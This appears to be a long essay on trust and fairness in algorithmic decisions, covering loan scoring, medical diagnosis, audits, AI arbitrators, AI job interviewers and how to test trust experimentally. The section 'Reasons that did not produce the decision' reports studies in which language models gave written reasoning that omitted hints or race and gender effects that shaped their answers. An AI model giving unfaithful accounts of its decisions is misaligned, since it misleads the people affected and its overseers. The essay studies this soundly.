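*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), a University of Toronto study, tested what happens when people can see for themselves how accurate a decision-maker is. The researchers showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, then learned whether the applicant had repaid. The best guessers earned a bonus.

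Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half that a statistical model had. The predictions were equally accurate under both labels, but not very good. Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the assessor had expected four of those eight to default. In one version, those four were split equally between men and women, and in the other they were all women.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small gap. The gap was about half a standard deviation when they said whether their own bank should use the assessor. They also trusted the model less to decide on real loans, and they rated it as less accurate even though they had seen the result of every prediction. In other experiments, beliefs about accuracy explain part of the gap in perceived fairness between humans and AI. This result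 suggests that a good record may not fully correct those beliefs.

Before the first error, participants rated the model and the analyst about the same. Afterwards, both ratings fell, but the model's fell further. This difference was clear only in the version where all the errors affected women. Participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. With about 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap after unbiased errors. People may react differently to biased errors in tasks other than lending.

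If errors reduce trust in software more than trust in people, a lender that publishes only its software's error rate may lose trust by being honest. It should also publish its staff's error rate on comparable cases, so that readers compare the software with the real alternative rather than with perfection. Mok and colleagues did not test the effect of such a comparison, because each participant saw only one assessor. Their participants were also observers with no loan at stake.

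### A more accurate diagnosis

Medicine now offers a stronger test because software has clearly outperformed doctors on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

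*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the cases as step-by-step simulations in which the doctor or AI had to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. The system's accuracy therefore depended partly on asking questions. A loan-scoring system that uses only a fixed form can't ask for information the form leaves out.

The comparison was with individual doctors, not specialist teams, and it did not measure trust or whether patients would recover better. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will interact with the system, and researchers could ask them about trust then.

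Studies of patients published earlier in 2026 suggest that trust may lag behind accuracy. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports a survey of men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it. They trusted their urologists more than AI, though most would consider an AI's recommendation. Several would accept its advice to continue monitoring without checking it, but none would accept its advice to start treatment without checking. Of the few who had low trust in AI, 75% still expected it to improve results for patients. People can evidently believe that a system is useful without being willing to depend on it.

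In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 86.2% of patients trusted health care institutions, but in interviews they said they trusted the doctor, not the AI. One wanted always to "have a doctor in front of you". Giddens would predict this. Luhmann could reply that these patients lacked experience with AI diagnosis, since 68.6% had never knowingly had an AI-assisted diagnosis. If trust in AI diagnosis rises as it becomes routine, without patients getting more time with doctors, that would support Luhmann.

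Unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation. In an older experiment by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, 40% of people offered a free stress assessment by a human signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* notes that both groups had read the same information about accuracy. Longoni and colleagues attributed such reluctance to a fear that software will overlook what is unusual about a person. A conversation might ease that fear by letting people describe what is unusual about them, but the experiment did not test this.

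Accurate software can also affect trust in the person who uses it. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, gave 1,762 American adults otherwise identical descriptions of a doctor. Those who read that the doctor used AI reported less trust and were less willing to seek the doctor's help. But participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, who had consulted an AI themselves, often trusted their doctor more when the doctor and the AI agreed. These patients could use the AI as a second opinion to check their own diagnosis.

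### Error rates, audits and certificates

Evidence of quality can increase patients' trust in medical AI. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight and evidence of an advantage over usual care each made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device.

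Information about how the maker managed safety had less influence. But both versions of the label described audits, one proactive and the other reactive, so this result does not show that patients don't care whether there is an audit. The approval raised trust even though it was fictional, but a label can't justify trust unless someone has checked the device.

For a lender, the most obvious figure to publish is overall accuracy, but it can be almost meaningless. If 95% of applicants would repay, software that approves everyone is 95% accurate. Applicants have more use for the false refusal rate:

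false refusal rate = creditworthy applicants refused ÷ all creditworthy applicants

The share of refused applicants who would have repaid is hard to calculate because the lender never sees what would have happened if it had lent to them. It can estimate the share by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If 80 out of 200 repay, about 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. Not all of those refusals were mistakes in the usual sense. A lender that turns away people with a 60% risk of default will refuse many who would have repaid, even if every fact in their files is correct.

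An audit lets an outsider check such figures. The auditor can examine past decisions, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in, say, gender. Outside bodies check medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples with known contents and checking their results. An audit is worth little if the organisation chooses which cases the auditor sees, so it helps to look for a statement of who chose them.

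In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that screens job candidates, and to publish a summary. The summary compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't have to report how often the software rejects people who could do the job, so it covers impartiality but not accuracy. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law.

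Certification replaces the figures with a verdict, which is easier for people to use but requires them to trust the certifier. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft type before it carries passengers. From December 2027, companies that sell credit-scoring software in the EU will have to assess whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, but they can do this assessment themselves. A certificate can also become outdated when the software changes, so the organisation should state which version the certificate covers so that a reviewer can compare it with the version in use.

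An applicant who thinks a lender wrongly refused her can't tell from its published error rate whether she is right, even if that rate has been well audited. If 5% of refusals are mistaken, hers could be one of them.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Accuracy and impartiality can also conflict, as can different measures of either one. In this invented example, a lender's software assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

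| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800, of whom 720 repay | 400, of whom 360 repay |
| Refused | 200, of whom 80 would have repaid | 600, of whom 240 would have repaid |
| False refusal rate | 10% | 40% |

In both groups, 90% of approved applicants repay and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can truthfully say that its decisions imply the same chance of repayment whichever group an applicant is in. But a creditworthy applicant in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A, and can justifiably call that unfair.

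In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that this kind of conflict is generally unavoidable when predictions are imperfect and the groups differ in how often they repay. An auditor can report both figures but can't determine which matters more, because that is a choice about values. The people affected may want a say in it.

Other decisions have no right answer to measure against. If a judge or an algorithm sentences someone to fifteen years for manslaughter, nothing that happens later can show that the sentence should have been twelve. A university can check whether the students it admitted graduated, but this doesn't show whether places should go to those most likely to graduate. In content moderation, accuracy often means agreement with human moderators, so software can score 95% while repeating the judgements that users dispute.

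People may sense this difference. Claudy and colleagues cite research by Noah Castelo and others in which people trusted algorithms more for tasks that seemed to need rational analysis than for those that seemed to need intuition or emotional intelligence.

An organisation can separate the parts of a decision that have a checkable answer from those that don't. For example, a university could publish how often it misreads grades, and an auditor could verify the figure. How to weigh grades against hardship has no checkable answer, so the university would have to defend its weighting and be willing to reconsider it.

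## Letting a conversational AI hear and answer people

A university that has to defend how it weighs grades against hardship, or a lender that answers questions about its scores, must spend staff time on everyone who asks. In the earlier example, a lender's software refuses 10,000 people. Speaking to each of them for fifteen minutes would take staff 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. A language model, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies, could hold the same conversations at any hour for much less money.

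This weakens the main practical argument for sending people only a letter. How valuable the conversation is to them depends on what the lender uses the model to do.

### Decision-maker, spokesman or intake clerk

Suppose the loan applicant tells a chatbot that her pay goes up next month.

If the conversational AI itself decides on loans, an applicant can change the result straight away by telling it about a pay rise. But her spelling, tone or willingness to keep arguing can also change the result, and the lender has no fixed formula to show her when she asks how much the pay rise counted.

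The model could instead explain the decisions of a separate scoring system that has already refused her. It can explain the score in as many ways as she likes, but the pay rise can't change the decision unless the scoring system takes it into account or the model can send her case back to someone.

A conversational AI working as an intake clerk interviews a loan applicant who reports a pay rise, asks when the rise takes effect and whether her employer can confirm it, and writes up her case for a loan officer. What she said then reaches someone with the authority to act on it, provided that the summary is accurate and the officer reads it.

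All three look like the same chat window to the applicant, so the lender should tell her at the start which one she is using. In the first two, software alone still decides, so under the GDPR she can ask for a person to intervene, and a chat with the model would not count as human intervention.

A chatbot that speaks for an organization can also get the rules wrong. In 2024, journalists at The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal there. The same year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

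### Confirming a summary before an arbitrator decides

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. The system handles construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely in writing, and both must agree to use it. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction arbitration awards, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association's announcement, describes the parties as the first level of human oversight.

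The association's guide, *AI Arbitrator*, sets out the process:

1. Each side submits its claims, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each side confirms the summary or corrects it.
2. The AI writes an overview of the whole case, with the main issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
3. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

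The first step lets the parties see how the AI has understood their argument while there is still time to correct it, a chance that human judges rarely offer.

However, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the analysis leaves out an argument that the summary stated correctly, they can find out only from the final award. Because the arbitrator has a finished draft in front of her, as the Nevada referee would, much depends on how closely she checks it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would notice such reliance if the award contained no glaring errors.

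The association reports, from its own early figures, that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure whether the parties trust the process. Its survey of arbitration professionals, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), found that regular users of AI trusted it more than others did, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The respondents were also not the people whose disputes the system decides.

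Asking people to confirm a summary probably works better in construction disputes than for loans. A building company's lawyers will read the summary closely, but a loan applicant on her phone may press "confirm" just to get to the next screen. A lender can test this with volunteers by putting an error in some summaries and counting how many people correct it. The association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the system is not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases.

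### Seventy thousand job applications

The largest trial of a conversational AI that listens to people comes from recruitment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. A further 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The agent disclosed that it was an AI as soon as the call began, and explained that a human recruiter, not the AI, would review the interview and make the decision.

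Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also more likely to start the job and to stay for a month. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired were no less productive. The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did.

The transcripts suggest that this was because more applicants got to tell the company about their experience and plans when the AI interviewed them. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the fourteen topics on the company's list, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, and recruiters cut interviews short much more often. But applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters, so although the AI gave them more voice, in the sense of getting their evidence on record, it may have given them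 less dialogue.

Applicants in both groups rated the interview about equally fair. Their willingness to recommend the company was also similar, averaging 8.97 on a ten-point scale for the AI and 8.84 for recruiters. They found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group, although the second figure represents only about twenty people. The survey measured fairness and satisfaction, not trust, and only 14% of those invited completed it.

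When applicants in the Philippines could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This is compatible with Claudy and colleagues' finding that participants mostly preferred a human, because those participants were choosing who would decide. The applicants were choosing only who would interview them, and knew that a human would decide either way. The AI could also interview them immediately. Applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking them to choose, and this may have swayed some of them.

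The results are good evidence that people will accept a machine that takes down their case for a human, but they provide little evidence about a machine that also decides. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the organisation if a human manager then reviewed the rejection. The review also warns that a fluent AI interviewer can still reward a way of talking that has nothing to do with the job.

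The arrangement also has drawbacks. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An organisation that uses automated interviews to save time may be tempted to cut this review, but it is how an applicant's words reach someone who can act on them.

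No trial of similar size seems to exist for chatbots that handle benefit claims, moderation appeals or insurance appeals. Those cases differ from job interviews because the person usually arrives after a refusal and wants it changed.

### Whether people feel heard by AI

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people feel heard when a machine responds to their troubles. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a response from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. Responses written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a response came from AI.

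The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to the account of the experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Later studies have also found that people rate responses lower when they are labelled as AI. In a replication described by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI wrote every response and only the label varied. People rated the responses labelled as human as more empathetic, but they rated these responses lower the more they suspected that AI had edited them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathetic and less reliable, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought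 it came from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. A lender may therefore gain little by adding an employee's name to its chatbot's messages.

Wenger and colleagues also let people choose between a human's response and an AI's. In four studies, participants who knew the source chose the human's response more often, but rated the AI's responses higher when they chose them. The first three studies used imaginary situations and responses written in advance. The AI's ratings may also have been higher because people picked it when they were in the mood to like it.

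Other recent results are more favourable to AI. Participants in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), who wanted support after verbal harassment, consistently felt more heard by language models than by human supporters. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 employed Americans who had experienced or imagined a minor slight. People worried less about what their supporter thought of them when it was an AI, and they found the AI more empathetic than they had expected. Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that if part of the benefit depends on low expectations, it may shrink as people get used to these systems.

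These studies measured feeling heard, perceived empathy or wellbeing rather than trust, and the AI in them had no power over anyone, so their findings are of limited use to a lender. An applicant mainly wants her pay rise to count, and a sympathetic reply that leaves the refusal in place may annoy her. She also has good reason to worry about being judged, since the lender is deciding whether to lend to her. If a friendly chatbot puts her at ease, she may mention missed payments that she would have kept from a loan officer. The lender therefore needs to tell her beforehand whether it will use what she says against her.

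Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, so a lender there can't leave the label off to get the benefit without the penalty. Someone who found out afterwards that they had been talking to an AI would also have a new reason to distrust the lender.

### Asking questions about a wrong answer

Unlike a letter, which gives everyone the same explanation, a chatbot can answer each person's own question. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two approaches in lending, though its participants acted as loan officers. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time.

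One group got no explanations. Others could look up explanations on a dashboard, request them from a chatbot with fixed options, or ask a language-model chatbot questions in their own words. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, and how often those who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

| Explanations | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
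|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 58% | 23% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 57% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer, and the most conversational kind had the largest effect. Participants who used the language model also understood least about which facts had driven the predictions, even though they spent about an hour on the task and the dashboard group spent 34 minutes. He and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

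One study found somewhat higher trust with conversational explanations than with a dashboard. It measured trust only once, at the end, so it can't show whether trust was higher in the specific cases where the AI was wrong. However, people given conversational explanations did rely more on wrong advice. The groups' final decisions were about equally accurate, so the extra trust, if real, was not warranted by any gain in accuracy.

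*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people notice a bad source. Undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer in one group and always for the wrong answer in another. The researchers then measured how often it changed people's minds in the fifth.

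When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them more often than one with a bad record. But the model that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of them. When another 128 students got no feedback, the record made no difference. The always-wrong model persuaded 89% of them and the always-right model 90%.

Each participant had felt very unsure about the fifth question, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a firm belief. But a refused applicant is in much the same position as the students without feedback. In another of the experiments, a conversation persuaded people more than a fixed message that simply gave the model's answer. Jones and colleagues measured reliance, and their participants had nothing to lose. Someone who has just been refused a loan may be harder to convince.

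Warnings may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a label changed how people saw a flattering AI but not how much it influenced them. More specific explanations look more promising. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people worked with an AI to answer questions, explanations that cited particular evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

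### Reasons that did not produce the decision

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A language model learns to write plausible text, so its explanation for refusing a loan may be plausible without being faithful. If an applicant asks why she was refused, the model that decided her case may cite her long repayment term because lenders often give that reason, even if the term did not affect the decision.

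Researchers have tested whether AI models mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

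Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same problem in a task closer to lending. In 2025 they had models screen job applications that differed only in names suggesting the applicant's race or gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had affected their decisions. A rejected applicant who asked for the reasons would have received a plausible explanation that omitted any effect of race or gender.

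But some evidence suggests that models' accounts of their decisions can be informative. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as loans or flats using weights that the researchers had picked at random and never described to them. When asked how much each factor counted, the models answered fairly accurately. Further training made their answers more accurate, even about choices it had not covered, so it may be possible to improve such accounts. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and a lender would need to test the version it uses.

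Jones and colleagues' experiments are especially relevant to the spokesman. Their models argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, so the reasons they gave were never why they took that side. Participants who knew the model kept getting things wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them, and rated the two explanations 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A lender could instruct a chatbot to defend every refusal, and applicants would probably struggle to tell it from one that was trying to explain them.

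Human officials also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. But these false accounts vary between officials, and colleagues may notice the errors, whereas a single model can give the same false account to every applicant.

### Tying answers to the score

A conversational model is easier to check if it only explains a separate scoring system's decisions than if it makes the decisions itself, because the lender can rerun the score. Suppose the applicant asks whether a shorter loan term would have helped. The model queries the scoring system with a term of 408 months instead of 480, the system returns an approval, and the model drafts a reply with that result. A separate program then compares the draft with the scoring system's output and blocks any figure or claim that doesn't match.

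This prevents invented reasons, but other errors are still possible. The model might misread her question and correctly answer a different one, or give her a true counterfactual that doesn't help her. The scoring system also can't explain why the lender uses gender at all, so if she asks that, the model should pass the question to a person.

A true answer doesn't make people rely on it sensibly, either. The language model in He and colleagues' experiment based its explanations on tools that analysed the actual predictions, but its users were still the worst at resisting wrong advice. References to the file may have a similar effect. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for historical archives, cites earlier work in which citations made people trust a chatbot's answers significantly more, even when the citations were random. The lender therefore has to check the references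 itself.

When a model makes the decision, the lender can test its explanation by changing details in the application, both those the explanation cites and those it leaves out. The lender needs to run each version several times because these models can give different answers to the same input. In a hypothetical case, the model refuses an application in all of 20 runs and gives low income as the reason. With a higher income, it still refuses 18 times, but when the first name is changed instead, it approves 15 times. The name evidently affects the decision more than the income does, even though the explanation cites income.

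The lender should also store its reasons when it makes the decision. Otherwise the model may produce a new reason each time the applicant disputes the last one. Asking about the same refusal in ten different ways and comparing the answers shows whether this is happening. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that when AI output supports a court's decision, the parties must be able to challenge how the output was produced, which makes the instructions given to the model evidence. An applicant's adviser would want to see the lender's instructions to the model too, along with the transcript of the conversation.

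This testing costs money, and some of it is unnecessary if the language model doesn't make the decision. A lender can calculate the score with a simple formula and use the model only to talk about it.

### More voice or a better imitation

People who favour conversational AI can point out that without it, people often don't contest decisions at all. In the American health insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance now use language models to draft appeals from a patient's denial letter, so the model helps the patient rather than the insurer. An AI can also let people finish when a busy official would cut them off. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, applicants who chose the AI scored lower in language and reasoning than those who chose a recruiter, which suggests that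 AI appeals to people who find an interview with a human harder.

The approach may extend to decisions about rules. Challenging a rule usually takes many people, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested ways to gather their views. Participants' ratings of procedural justice did not clearly differ between a direct discussion and a process in which AI agents deliberated, but the study concerned policy, not decisions about participants' own cases.

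Critics reply that language models are very good at making people feel heard, which is different from being heard. A model that warmly restates a person's view but changes nothing has not shown her the respect that Waldron thought a hearing should. If a patient uses a model to write to her insurer and the insurer uses a model to read the letter, the exchange is between two programs, and the patient may never have put the case in her own words.

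In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked to a flattering AI over three weeks felt increasingly understood by it but not by other people, and they became less satisfied with their real social interactions. The study was about personal advice, but it shows that people can feel more understood without much else improving. A lender that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction gives its developers a reason to make customers feel understood. The frustration effect would then protect customers less, because they would be slower to notice that nobody had acted on what they said.

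A trial could test part of this disagreement. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a randomised study of about 2,000 consultants who have either no structured way to give their views, a survey run by people, or a conversation with an AI. The study aims to separate two ways voice might help, by passing on useful information and by affecting how employees feel. If an AI passes on information as well as a person does, it could improve decisions even for people who don't feel respected when talking to it.

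The value of a chatbot that explains refusals depends largely on how it affects appeals. In the earlier invented example, a lender wrongly refuses 500 people, of whom 100 appeal and 80 succeed. Suppose a chatbot explained refusals so persuasively that half of those 100 people gave up. At the same success rate, the lender would correct only 40 mistakes, though its customers might well report feeling better treated. A chatbot that used the same model and sounded just as attentive could increase corrections by spotting possible errors and helping people appeal.

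## Testing whether a procedure earns trust and deserves it

If customers complain less after a lender introduces a chatbot, the lender can't tell from that alone whether they trust it more or have given up. It could find out by experiment, offering some applicants a conversation about its decisions and comparing them with applicants who weren't offered one.

### Choosing the measure

The lender should choose one main measure in advance. Suppose it asks six unrelated questions and counts as an effect any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A chatbot that has no effect would then have about a 26% chance of appearing to work on at least one question (1 − 0.95⁶).

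The main measure should be a question asking how much applicants trust the lender or its score, not a rating of fairness or satisfaction. An even better measure is a choice with something at stake, such as whether refused applicants let the lender keep their file and reassess them automatically when their circumstances change. Some will agree for convenience, but the arrangement is equally convenient for both groups, so a difference in how many agree would suggest a difference in trust.

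The lender should survey applicants a few days after the decision and again about six months later, because a pleasant conversation may improve someone's mood for a day without changing what she would risk with the lender.

### Randomising the conversation

Organisations can randomise a feature on a live system. In *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, Kim, McDonald and colleagues worked with Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, and randomised an announcement of community guidelines to people who joined certain new groups. A lender could send all refused applicants the same kind of letter and choose by lottery which of them also get a call from a loan officer. It can't withhold the legal right to human intervention from the comparison group, but it can vary what it offers beyond that.

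The lender should compare everyone it offered a call, including those who turned it down, with everyone it did not offer one. People who accept a call may already think better of the lender than people who ignore the offer.

A conversation before the decision creates another problem because it can change who gets the loan. Suppose the calls reveal facts that lead the lender to approve 50 applicants it would otherwise have refused. The comparison group still has 50 such people among its refusals, so the refused applicants in the two groups are no longer alike. The lender should therefore first compare the two full groups, including both approved and refused applicants. To learn how a call affects refused applicants, it can separately randomize who gets a call among people it has already refused, and ask them all about trust before it decides any appeals.

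### Whether people mostly judge by the result

The main objection to procedural accounts of trust is that people judge a decision by what they get from it. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people in Germany take part in four simulated allocations of work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and an AI supposedly decided, but the researchers chose at random whether each person got what they had asked for.

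A favourable result raised trust in the system by 0.65 points on a five-point scale and perceived procedural fairness by 0.83 points, although the procedure was the same. Outcome favourability was the strongest predictor of every rating the researchers collected. They also gave people no explanation, a short list of the criteria, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The data favoured the conclusion that explanations had no effect on trust or perceived fairness.

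This is strong evidence that results matter, but weaker evidence that procedure does not. All participants could state their preferences, so the experiment did not test the effect of having a voice. The explanations described how the system worked in general and came before the result, so participants could not learn from them why they had lost. Each participant saw both good and bad results but only one kind of explanation, which probably made the results more noticeable. Participants also knew that the allocations would not affect them.

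In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) addressed that last weakness by studying real allocations of course topics at a German university. They told some of the 329 students that a lecturer had allocated the topics and others that an AI had. This made no difference to how fair students found the process, how much they trusted it or how they reacted emotionally, and nor did telling them that the process was fair. Their ratings followed how favourable they considered their topic. But the researchers did not randomise who got a good topic, so a student who was happy with the course may have rated both the topic and the process highly. They also assigned whole courses to each version, and 39 courses give less information than 329 separately assigned students would.

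People judge decisions by the result even when they have nothing to gain. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users to rate decisions about other people's posts. They randomised whether the post stayed up and whether the decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. They combined five ratings, including trust and impartiality, into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

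Going from complete disagreement with a decision to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points. The largest difference between decision-makers was 1.8 points, with the expert panel scoring higher than the algorithm. Pan and colleagues had picked posts that divided people, so agreement may matter less in routine cases. One of the five ratings was satisfaction with how the decision-maker had handled the post, which is close to asking whether people agreed, but the pattern was similar when the researchers analysed each rating separately. No version of the process included dialogue, so the study shows only that agreement affects the score more than a short description of who decided.

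A lender that ignores how loan decisions affect trust can easily credit conversations with an increase they did not cause. Suppose trust averages 3.5 among approved applicants and 2.5 among refused ones. If the lender introduces calls in the same month that it raises its approval rate from 60% to 70%, average trust rises from 3.1 to 3.2 even if the calls have no effect. The lender should survey enough approved and refused applicants to analyse each group separately.

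### Whether procedure matters most to people who lose

Defenders of procedural accounts can accept that results matter more than procedure. A lender can't approve everyone, but it can change how it treats the people it refuses. They add that procedure matters most to people who are refused, because someone who gets what she wanted has little reason to ask how the decision was made. In 1996, the psychologists Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed research, mostly on human decision-makers, and found this pattern in many studies.

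The table shows what the pattern would look like for a lender, with invented averages on a five-point trust scale.

| | No call | Call | Gain from the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Refused | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Here the result matters more than the call, since even refused applicants who got a call trust the lender less than approved applicants who didn't get one. But the call raises trust five times as much among refused applicants as among approved ones. To test the reply, a lender has to compare the gains in both groups, because calls that raise trust among refused applicants might raise it just as much among approved ones.

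Few experiments on automated decisions have compared winners with losers. In the bail study by Chen and colleagues, John Smith always lost, and in the study by Yurrita and colleagues, Kim's loan application always failed. The 2025 allocation experiment did make the comparison. Its researchers expected a short explanation to help mainly after a bad result, but they found evidence against this for both trust and fairness. That counts against the reply where the procedural feature is a general explanation, though a hearing or an individual answer could still work differently.

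The balance between results and procedure may also depend on the system and the country. *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, 2024) summarises experiments with social scoring, in which a system rates people's behaviour. When the system was not transparent, people's own results biased how legitimate they found it. Perceived procedural fairness was also strongly linked to legitimacy. But in preliminary results from Loefflad's survey of users of local social credit systems in China, legitimacy depended mainly on whether the system seemed effective and gave them good results, and only weakly on procedure. An organisation that operates in several countries should therefore run its test in each one.

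### How many people the test needs

Testing whether a conversation helps one group more than another takes far more participants than testing whether it helps at all. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed about 5,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting whether a hearing helps human decision-makers more than algorithms. The same number gave only a 75% chance for interpretable decisions.

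A standard approximation shows why. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold:

people needed to show that a feature has an effect ≈ (5.6 × spread ÷ effect)²

people needed to show that two effects differ ≈ (11.2 × spread ÷ difference between the effects)²

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary, and the formulas assume groups of equal size. The multiplier is twice as large in the second formula because the researcher estimates each effect from only half the participants and then subtracts one uncertain estimate from the other. Doubling the multiplier quadruples the number of people needed. In the bail experiment, the spread was about 1.8 points on the seven-point scale, which gives these figures.

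| What the researcher wants to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A hearing raises ratings by 0.29 points | About 1,200 |
| A hearing adds 0.29 points more for humans than for algorithms | About 4,800 |
| A hearing adds 0.13 points more for humans than for algorithms | About 24,000 |

The last row is close to the difference the researchers found. If the true difference is that small, even their experiment had little chance of detecting it.

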